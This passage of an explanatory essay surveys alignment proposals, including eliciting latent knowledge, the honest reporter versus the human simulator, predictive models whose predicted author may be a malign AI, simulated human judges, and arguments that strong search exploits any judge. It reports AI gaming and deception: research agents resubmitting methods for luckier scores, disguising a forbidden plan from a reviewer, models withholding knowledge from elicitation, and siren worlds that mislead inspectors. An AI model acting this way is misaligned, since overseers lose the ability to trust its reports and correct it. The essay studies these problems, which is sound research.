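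The designers could also make the prior unpredictable. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so attackers gain by concentrating on languages that give their universe a short description. If the designers chose the language using precise details of recent history, attackers would have to simulate that history in full to know which language to prepare for. Xu warns that the simulation might be easy in some universes, and that attackers might be able to share the work.

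Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, would like to remove the attackers' hypotheses altogether. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life and what such beings tend to want. In principle, designers could use it to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations, though she says this might be very difficult in practice. The knowledge could be dangerous, because an AI that understood possible simulators well enough could work out what they would demand. She therefore thinks people would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from simulators.

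Xu's last suggestion requires no new mathematics. If every civilisation distrusts the universal prior and keeps it out of important decisions, nobody has a reason to spend resources manipulating it. An AI running on QACI would create such a reason, because it would use the prior to make important decisions.

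## Judgement by people in the predicted future

QACI and HCH both consult hypothetical people, namely a researcher in a week that never happened and copies of a man that will never exist. In an appendix to their work on the vault, Christiano and colleagues instead propose consulting people in the futures that an AI must predict in order to plan. The AI should choose its actions by what some of those people would think of them.

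People today can usually tell whether a possible version of themselves tomorrow is safe, well and fit to make the next decision, even though they can't say which distant future is best. To judge this they need to know what the AI predicts, so the proposal assumes a reporter, a part of the AI trained to answer questions about predicted events in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of making the reporter honest "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The knowledge is latent because the AI uses it to make predictions but doesn't reveal it in its normal output.

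### A chain of delegates

The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different predicted world. On Monday the vault's owner asks the reporter about the people in those worlds and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. She will usually pick the Tuesday version of herself, but she could pick someone wiser. The AI then predicts whom that person would pick from the same set of worlds, and so on. In the table, the first choice follows an example from the appendix and the other two are invented.

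| Who chooses | Candidates | What the reporter reveals | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner on Monday | Herself on Tuesday if the AI locks the door, or if it doesn't | With the door unlocked, she misses a meal | Herself behind the locked door |
| That Tuesday self | Herself on Wednesday after a quiet evening, or after a night without sleep | The tired one is about to sign a contract she hasn't read | The rested one |
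| That Wednesday self | Herself on Thursday, or a friend | Both are well, and the friend has studied the next decision for years | The friend |

None of these people has to judge the next century. After many more links, the last delegate, called H_limit, should understand enough to compare whole futures. This understanding may extend to questions that people now lack the concepts for, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. The AI takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like most.

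In the full proposal, delegates would also express views about the world at every step. Because the future is uncertain, they would choose between probability distributions over people. This requires a rule for combining opinions, which Christiano and colleagues leave for later.

According to this argument, the AI only has to foresee that future people will want to be alive, safe and able to act on their conclusions, so it doesn't need to predict a century of philosophy. It can protect people and gather resources for them while they decide what they want. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to reason similarly about its own future copies, so the helpful AI's main extra task is to understand what today's people mean by "safe". The argument assumes that protecting people doesn't put the AI at much of a disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals, and that people can accept a future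 in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide.

Each delegate may also choose slightly badly, and the errors could add up. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because what they do today affects who they become tomorrow. But even if the chain adds no new danger, it may not lead somewhere good. Christiano has since said that he doesn't have much confidence in people doing this well, even apart from any worries about AI.

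### Judges who live in a different future

If the people in each predicted world rated their own world, the AI could get high ratings by making them easy to please, which might be much easier than earning them money in a competitive economy. The appendix therefore separates the person who rates a world from the people who live in it. The chain first determines who the judge is, and the AI then chooses an action based on that judge's ratings of all the worlds.

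Suppose, with invented numbers, that under plan A the AI keeps the diamond safe, and people in the resulting future would rate the outcome 7 out of 10. Under plan B, the AI loses the diamond but persuades everyone to be delighted with an empty vault, so people in that future would give it 10. If their ratings counted, the AI would choose B. A delegate from a third possible future, who learns from the reporter that the vault is empty, might give A 7 and B 2. If only the delegate's ratings counted, the AI would choose A, however delighted the people in B were.

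Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested on trained agents, uses the same principle. The principle protects the judge only if the judge looks at the facts of the other world. A delegate who finds a future bewildering may conclude that it must be good because everyone in it looks happy. The inhabitants' opinion then affects the judgement, so the AI can again gain by manipulating them. Christiano's answer is to keep the steps short, so that someone in 2029 judges whether 2030 looks good, after someone in 2028 has vouched for the person in 2029.

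### Christiano's reasons and Wei Dai's questions

Dai asked why Christiano preferred this approach to his 2012 formalisation. One reason was an objection Dai had raised, that an AI might become powerful without being able to reason about a definition as abstract as the 2012 one. The new version relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. A reporter might also be able to answer questions about a diamond or a missed meal, whereas the 2012 version depends on the result of an enormous calculation.

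Christiano was also uneasy about relying on hypothetical people in circumstances unlike any real person's, because they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new delegates live in the real world under their AI's protection. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell from their surroundings that they were one of the people defining the AI's goal.

Dai pointed out that a long chain could end with someone in a very improbable future. An AI that wanted power would only need to predict probable futures, so it might know little about this person. Christiano replied that he wanted delegates very similar to the people who would actually exist, because unfamiliar ones would be hard to predict and might behave strangely.

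Dai also asked how H_limit, who is busy with their own life, could give an opinion on what the AI should do today. Copying H_limit into a virtual room and explaining the situation would create another person who knows that they aren't living in the real world. Christiano's solution was to ask each person only what they want from their own future, much as they would instruct their AI. If the AI can't provide it, perhaps because it failed to gather resources years earlier, that counts against the earlier action and the AI explores a different one, without the person needing to know.

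Christiano didn't think the strong form of this could work. A delegate might realise that something in their past was a mistake but keep quiet, because the admission would favour a future in which they don't exist. More generally, people might look for signs that a future is their own and prefer it. The AI's failures would then stop counting against it, and it would lose its reason to gather resources. He thought that restoring this reason might mean giving up the separation that prevents manipulation. The scheme needs judges who live ordinary lives and think about their own futures, but who also rate other futures fairly.

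### Narrow questions and subtle manipulation

Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, in which the reporter answers questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. In one example, Bob picks a random number between 1 and 10 and says 7, because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. The reporter may answer that the choice was random, since people don't expect further explanation. Bob then names Paris as the capital of France. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such facts, the reporter must not answer that he learned it at school. It has to distinguish the normal explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe the machine.

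This standard leaves out subtle manipulation (influence on formation, in the terms used for the vault), which changes what people eventually want without any step they would recognise as harmful. For example, a brilliant marketer might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. The reporter could truthfully confirm that this person had been safe and well throughout.

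The chain is supposed to deal with it by comparing possible worlds. Before seeing any advertisement, the person has no strong preference between a thousand harmless-looking ones. If 999 of their later selves rate a world full of paperclips at 0.1 and one rates it at 1, the average is only about 0.101, so the marketer gains almost nothing by finding the one advertisement that works. This doesn't require anyone to understand how that advertisement works.

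To calculate that average, the AI has to know what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even with an honest reporter. The average can also be wrong. For example, if people stayed sane only in normal air, and most other mixtures slowly drove them mad in ways an observer wouldn't notice, an average over all mixtures would favour madness. Christiano and colleagues add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to, and call the whole approach their current best guess.

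### The honest reporter and the human simulator

All of this fails if the reporter misleads the people who rely on it. The obvious way to train a reporter is to connect it to the predictor's internal workings and reward it for correct answers in simple cases. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault while people who watched and understood everything supplied the answers. The developers would then hope that the reporter kept answering honestly in cases too complicated for people to follow.

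An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the reporter finds the diamond among those points and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

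Training may not distinguish between the two reporters. If the people who supplied the answers were right in every training case, both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss. Which reporter training produces then depends on what else it favours, such as simplicity, and the human simulator could easily be simpler if the predictor represents the world in a very unfamiliar way. If those people made a systematic mistake, the human simulator would get a lower loss because it would copy the mistake.

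People with better information can still misjudge what an AI has done. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and iterated amplification work perfectly, so that AI assistants improve people's understanding as far as the computing budget allows. A reporter could then simulate these people, and it would fail only when the AI tampered with the camera in a way that even they couldn't understand.

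Developers could also look for inconsistent answers. Suppose an action has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand the action and would give each possibility a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator attributes this to one cause or the other, as a person would, but hardly ever to both. Its answers therefore give each cause about a 25% chance, but give the two together less than 1%, compared with about 6% if they were independent. An honest reporter would treat them as independent, so developers could penalise this negative correlation. But a more elaborate simulator could learn to add false correlations in the opposite direction.

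Christiano and colleagues test such ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. The method loses if the breaker can describe even one possible predictor for which the method produces a clearly wrong answer that contradicts information the predictor holds. To count as a solution, a method must survive every such case and use little more computing than ordinary training. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

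### The 2022 prize

The centre then invited outsiders to act as builders. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to overcome the counterexamples the centre had already listed, and the centre then found new ones. The table gives some of the main ideas.

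| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward answers that vary more | A human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and varies its answers among stories that fit the footage |
| Reward answers that help another AI | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
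| Require similar answers in similar situations | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes too fast for the camera | A small change inside the predictor can mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A predictor starts to represent the world in a completely new way, and simulating a person is easier than translating it |

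Another idea was to train on a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that the model would extrapolate to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn to imitate a judge who was better than any in training but could still be fooled. Labelling each example with the quality of its judge wouldn't necessarily help, because the model might behave badly when given a label that the training process could never have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training a model under several levels of oversight and then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The same objection applies, since no ideal evaluator takes part in the training.

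The contest drew many good entries but no solution. Most explored approaches the centre had already considered, and they converged more than it had expected. The centre's counterexamples describe what could happen, and some need extra pessimistic assumptions, so a method that fails on them could still work on the AI systems people actually build.

### Experiments since the prize

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity reveals the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). They trained 96 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

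The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, using only Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured success as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5. Averaged over the tasks, the benchmark for untruthful behaviour was 0.53 and the benchmark for truthful behaviour was 0.87. The best probing method closed 75% of that gap, reaching about 0.79. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, it closed 89%. Two methods that learned from all the examples without labels closed only 15% and 36%. A separate detector of unusual internal activity distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

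So these models represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a simple probe could often find it. But the experimenters had trained the same models to give Alice the right answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the hard cases to be those where a familiar idea, such as a diamond being in a room, corresponds to a very complicated pattern inside the predictor.

Later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by ordinary questioning and by examining the model's internal workings, and they call the work a proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an external probe or decoder.

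Harder tests have been less encouraging. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can learn to evade the paper's method of reading its knowledge, and recommends using the method alongside other checks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) describes a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code. The model resisted every elicitation method tried, although its written reasoning showed evidence of the solution it was withholding. The paper doesn't claim that the model would resist every possible method.

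*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under that feedback will simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator. This second result applies to any training method that doesn't favor one AI over another when both perform equally well in training.

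The theorem shows that such a method can't guarantee an honest AI, not that it will produce a dishonest one. It doesn't rule out methods that use something besides behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the model's internal workings. They assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same set of variables, so they don't address the problem of an unfamiliar predictor. They offer no solution, and none of the work described here, up to October 2026, provides one that meets the worst-case standard. The chain of delegates therefore still lacks the reporter it depends on.

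## Language models standing in for human researchers

The chain of delegates needs an honest reporter, and the other simulated deliberations need a faithful model of a person. Nobody has built either, but language models already predict what people write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses how developers could safely use these models if nobody ever solves the reporter problem. Its main suggestion is to have them predict the work of human researchers.

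### Asking a predictor for years of research

The developer describes an observation, such as a researcher starting a project, and the model predicts a later one, such as the report on the researcher's desk after a year. To predict the report well, the model has to infer roughly what the researcher would have done in between. Similarly, developers could have the model predict what a forum for alignment research will publish in 2050.

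A prompt can only specify what someone would see, not what is true. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote a report presenting a supposed solution. The new heading made a confident report more likely, but it didn't ensure that the solution was correct. GPT-3.5 also seemed to treat text dated in the future as fiction, so a request for research from 2050 might produce what someone today would write if they were pretending to be in 2050. Labelling every training text with its true date and web address might help.

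The more serious danger is that the predicted author may be another AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990 and by a computer in 2022. Similarly, as AI systems improve, a model asked to predict excellent research becomes more likely to predict the work of an AI, which may have aims of its own. That AI could write a false solution designed to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. This matters even if the predictor isn't very intelligent, because a person trying to write what a malign AI would write is also a bad source of advice.

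The danger grows quickly as people become less likely to produce the requested research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malign AI already exists and would fake whatever the developers ask to see. If people had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the research, the probability that an AI wrote it is about 1%. That probability rises to 50% if people had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and to 99% if they had a 1 in 100,000 chance. The attacker in QACI's simplicity prior could also replace the researcher unnoticed, but here the AI only has to be a plausible author in our own world.

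Hubinger and colleagues go through a series of safeguards, and find a limit to each.

| Safeguard | Why it might help | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe a future in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips | Nobody is likely to build a powerful AI there | A malign AI may exist already and be faking the disaster |
| Train only on old data and predict the past | Powerful AI was less likely then | The model loses recent knowledge, and developers can ask for less |
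| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn that AI authors never appear | Some may slip through, and an AI could get people to write its text |
| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method | An AI author would be more likely to mean well | Someone has to know which method is safer |
| Run many short projects side by side | People could plausibly have done each one | Every run may be another chance of getting an AI author |
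| Ask only for what people could plausibly produce | People remain the likeliest authors | Nothing beyond human ability is available |

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the limit on the parallel runs rules out most schemes that feed one simulation's output into another. One such scheme would produce a century of thought by predicting a year's work, giving the result to another predicted researcher, and repeating. But a year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than to take a year. If each overnight appearance has a 1 in 50 chance, two in a row have a 1 in 2,500 chance, and a malign AI is then the better explanation. HCH and QACI both feed one simulation's output into another, so a predictor of this kind couldn't safely supply their answers.

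The predictor may also account for its own influence. If people trade on its forecast of a share price, forecasting a fall can cause one, and a model that looks for forecasts that come true might forecast a fall for that reason. Developers could ask about a world in which everyone ignored the forecast because of the value of a random number, though the predictor might treat tampering by an AI as a likely explanation for that value. Simulated people may also realise that they are in a simulation. If a company makes decisions by simulating interviews with a successful chief executive, for example, the questions may reveal this to him, and nobody knows how he would react.

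Hubinger and colleagues still thought in 2023 that using language models carefully as predictors was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from them. They admitted that predicting the future is safe mainly when dangerous AI is unlikely anyway. They were also unsure how far a chatbot trained with human feedback is still a predictor.

### Copies of a thousand people

Even without a hostile author, the prediction has to match what the person would say or do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played five economic games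 for real money.

The researchers put each person's interview into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. Some prompts also included the person's answers to other survey questions. The participants repeated the tests two weeks later so the researchers could measure how often people gave the same answer both times.

| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
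| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole sample's most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model told only age, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

These results come from a later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The original version is known for its figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own answers, not the share of answers it got right. By the same measure, the simulation now scores 87% when given the interview and 92% when given both the interview and survey answers. But giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%, so these scores look more impressive than they are. With the interview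 alone, the simulation closes half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. With both, it closes two thirds.

That is still impressive for two hours of talk. It is also relevant to Wei Dai's doubt that an AI could form a usable model of a person from raw data. A language model with general knowledge of people and a plain-language account of one person can infer many opinions that the person never stated. Dai's example gave the AI no such account, so his objection to formal definitions stands.

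The results from the games are less encouraging, because the extra information didn't help at all. The simulated people acted more like earnings maximizers than the real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. An AI that relied on such a simulation might serve people according to how they describe themselves in interviews rather than how they behave.

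Groups of simulated people have faults that individual accuracy doesn't reveal. With the fullest information, the spread of answers was 87% of the real spread, and the average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for real people. In five psychology experiments, the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A panel of these simulated people would disagree too little and have opinions that were too strongly correlated, which is a drawback for any deliberation that relies on participants to notice one another's mistakes.

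### Ten million laboratory choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to imitate people in general. They took Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They called the result Centaur. For each experiment they trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, with the measure

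−log P(the choice the person made)

averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, and the other two gave it 56% and 57%.

In that test, Centaur received the person's real earlier choices before each prediction, so its mistakes never carried over into the next one. A simulated thinker can build only on its own earlier thoughts. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur continue from its own choices in some tasks. In a gambling game with two options, it earned an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did.

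They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of its training. Centaur scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92, but that score means it typically assigned a probability of only 19% to the answer a person gave. Scores from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, because some tasks offer more options than others. Still, logical reasoning is the closest of these tests to research, and people's answers there were hard to predict.

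Critics soon found that Centaur behaved in ways people don't. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. Bowers and his colleagues found in their own tests that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur contains no proposal about how thinking works and could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with the mind.

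This last objection matters a good deal for a simulated judge, because a person thinking for a thousand years is very far from any situation anyone has observed. A model might still work in such situations if it captures the causes of people's choices, but merely fitting the choices gives no grounds for expecting that it will.

Centaur may be good enough for less demanding purposes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that psychological theories developed from simulated participants can carry over to humans. In fifty experiments, Centaur simulated participants who each made about 96 choices. Language-model agents developed theories from these experiments, and the researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people.

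Park's surveys and Centaur's experiments reward a model for giving the answer a person gives now, so neither tests reflection. Park's study treats a different answer two weeks later as inconsistency and lowers the benchmark accordingly. But deliberation is meant to let people change their minds, and the test is whether the simulated person does so for reasons the real person would accept. Researchers could begin to test this by interviewing people before and after they studied a question for a year, but for longer periods there are no real people to compare with.

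### Staying on course for days

Long runs cause practical problems well before the question arises of whether a solitary thinker's values would survive for centuries. In 2023, a group that included several of Park's later co-authors put 25 language-model characters in a simulated town, where they made friends and spread news. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the characters lost coherence within hours of simulated time unless they could look up past experiences and regularly reflect on them. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that even this kind of memory gets worse over long periods, and that the characters may all begin to behave alike. These findings concern models from 2023, and later ones can work for much longer.

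Language models doing research still lose track of their instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write a research paper. The agents acknowledged the rules at the start but ignored more of them as the days passed. Both final papers were over the length limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool it had. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost instructions when their software compressed the record of earlier work to save space. A software fault forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, but the two failed in much the same ways.

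Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, avoided very long sessions. Their agents began each attempt afresh and read notes on what they had already tried, much like the researcher in QACI. The agents also shared a forum. They did worse without it in one comparison, but this is weak evidence because each condition was run only once. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and their scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this setup with one unbroken session, so we can't tell how much the notes contributed.

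### Research that a benchmark can score

These two studies tested whether a model can do a researcher's work, without asking it to imitate a particular person. Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and complying with harmful requests. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce one fault at a time in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

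The judges were three to five benchmarks for each fault. Some applied fixed rules, and others used a language model as the grader. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 would therefore get 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. If a method gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4, and a zero on any benchmark makes the combined score zero. An agent therefore gained little by exploiting the errors of one benchmark. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret and ran Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

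The best-scoring method for each fault improved results on the secret benchmark in all ten cases, and Petri showed improvement almost everywhere. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The people had to submit an idea without seeing it tested, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Selecting the best result also inflates the winning score, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. In a better-controlled comparison, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no noticeable difference.

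In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. Petri was both the target and the measure of success, so no independent measure confirms the gain.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This deliberately exploits the optimiser's curse. It was the only form of cheating that worked, although none of the methods the researchers reported came from it. In other cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so it was checking its own work, and the true number may be higher.

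These results also make the problem of the predicted author more pressing, because a predictor with information about such agents has good grounds to attribute a strong new safety method to one of them.

These results are much weaker evidence about deliberation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an AI that they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is this hard to supervise. No benchmark can score a conclusion about what people would want after long reflection, because nobody knows the correct answer.

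### Research that its original authors judged

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no answer key. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a table of data has changed in character. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra money for computing, and access to the web, but could not see the original paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, from 1 (strong rejection) to 6 (strong acceptance). One of the agents' papers got a 2 and the other got a 1.

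The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. Then they dropped those ideas after small or artificial tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who graded its paper, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

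This drift differs from the loss of instructions and is perhaps worse for a simulated philosopher. The agents never started over, even though they could have launched fresh copies of themselves with no record of the failed attempts. They didn't become dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

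The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. The organisers note that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

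The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. Over many rounds this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues take the copy's reviews as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it, in which case training against such a reviewer could bring quick progress. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

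## Whether any judge can withstand strong search

A more faithful simulation of a researcher would still make some errors as a judge. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that no improvement to the judge will be enough if the AI's goal is to get a high rating from it. His argument has three premises.

1. An AI with this goal looks for whatever raises the rating. A plan that misleads the judge serves the goal as well as a good plan does, and serves it better if the judge rates it higher.
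2. The AI chooses from an enormous number of plans. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰. Some of these plans will mislead any judge that people could realistically build or define.
3. A capable enough AI will find one of those plans.

The AI will therefore eventually get a high rating without doing what its designers wanted. A better judge is harder to mislead, but this only delays the failure.

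The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Turner doesn't prove. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an equally capable AI, and about 90% confident even if the judge is somewhat smarter than the AI, though he accepts that a rule which ranks a good plan above every misleading one may exist in theory. He also notes that simple goals don't seem to help, because an AI could mislead a judge about whether it has planted flowers or petted a dog, much as it could about human values. To Turner, this suggests that the problem comes from aiming at ratings rather than from the goals themselves.

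A rule that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else is an obvious exception, because it can't be exploited. Turner accepts this and limits his claim to plans the designers couldn't have written themselves, which are the plans that make a capable AI worth having.

In one of Turner's examples, a group of amplified humans, people with greatly improved abilities, spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century, then write down the number. Turner expects that some plan, in the form of a long sequence of commands, would impair all of them as they studied it, so that they stopped early and wrote down something huge. This requires no tampering with a file or a computer, and the people don't have to exist. For example, a plan's score could be defined as the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. Defining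 the judge mathematically, as Christiano did in 2012, therefore doesn't answer the argument.

Wei Dai replied that in the group's place he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code. Turner answered that the AI would still find a way to exploit the procedure unless all of it was perfectly robust. Dai's judge is harder to fool, since the plan can't affect him before he is ready. But the more plans he refuses to read, the less useful the AI is, and he still has to know which ones to refuse.

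### Two children

Turner also imagines a mother whose child has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and in the other, about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two children act alike. Then the second notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans slightly higher if they involve being near the teacher, so he starts spending more time near the teacher and less on his work. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, whereas the first child has no reason to look for anything like that.

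Turner's argument applies only to an agent whose main or sole aim is a favourable judgement, however it was trained. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a judgement, but their aim is to have fun. A chatbot trained against a reward model may not aim for a high score, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Training can still produce outputs that exploit a judge's errors, as the experiments on over-optimisation showed with models too weak to exploit them deliberately.

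### Futures that look good on inspection

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong made a related argument about choosing between whole futures. He starts with an evil AI under tight control. People ask it for possible future worlds, inspect each one, and have it bring about one they approve of. The AI must carry out these steps honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to present. It would present a "siren world", which hides something hideous but is irresistible to anyone who inspects it.

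Armstrong describes how he might come to approve of such a world. At first it looks complicated and wrong, but something about it seems worth investigating. As he explores, he seems to learn what he has always valued, and every doubt turns into another confirmation. The suffering takes place at a level of detail he will never examine. The AI can easily hide it there, because a universe is far more complicated than any set of checks a person could apply.

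A wide enough search would come across siren worlds even if no evil AI had designed them. They might be rare, since concealing misery takes extra machinery that a happy world doesn't need. But a happy world also has to outscore what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which may have no hidden evil but are entirely geared to impressing the inspector. Suppose one superintelligence looks after people who are happy and free, while another controls convincing human-like puppets. If both know the scale that an outside observer will use, the second can score higher because it can make its puppets do whatever the scale rewards, such as constantly saying they are happy, which really happy people don't do.

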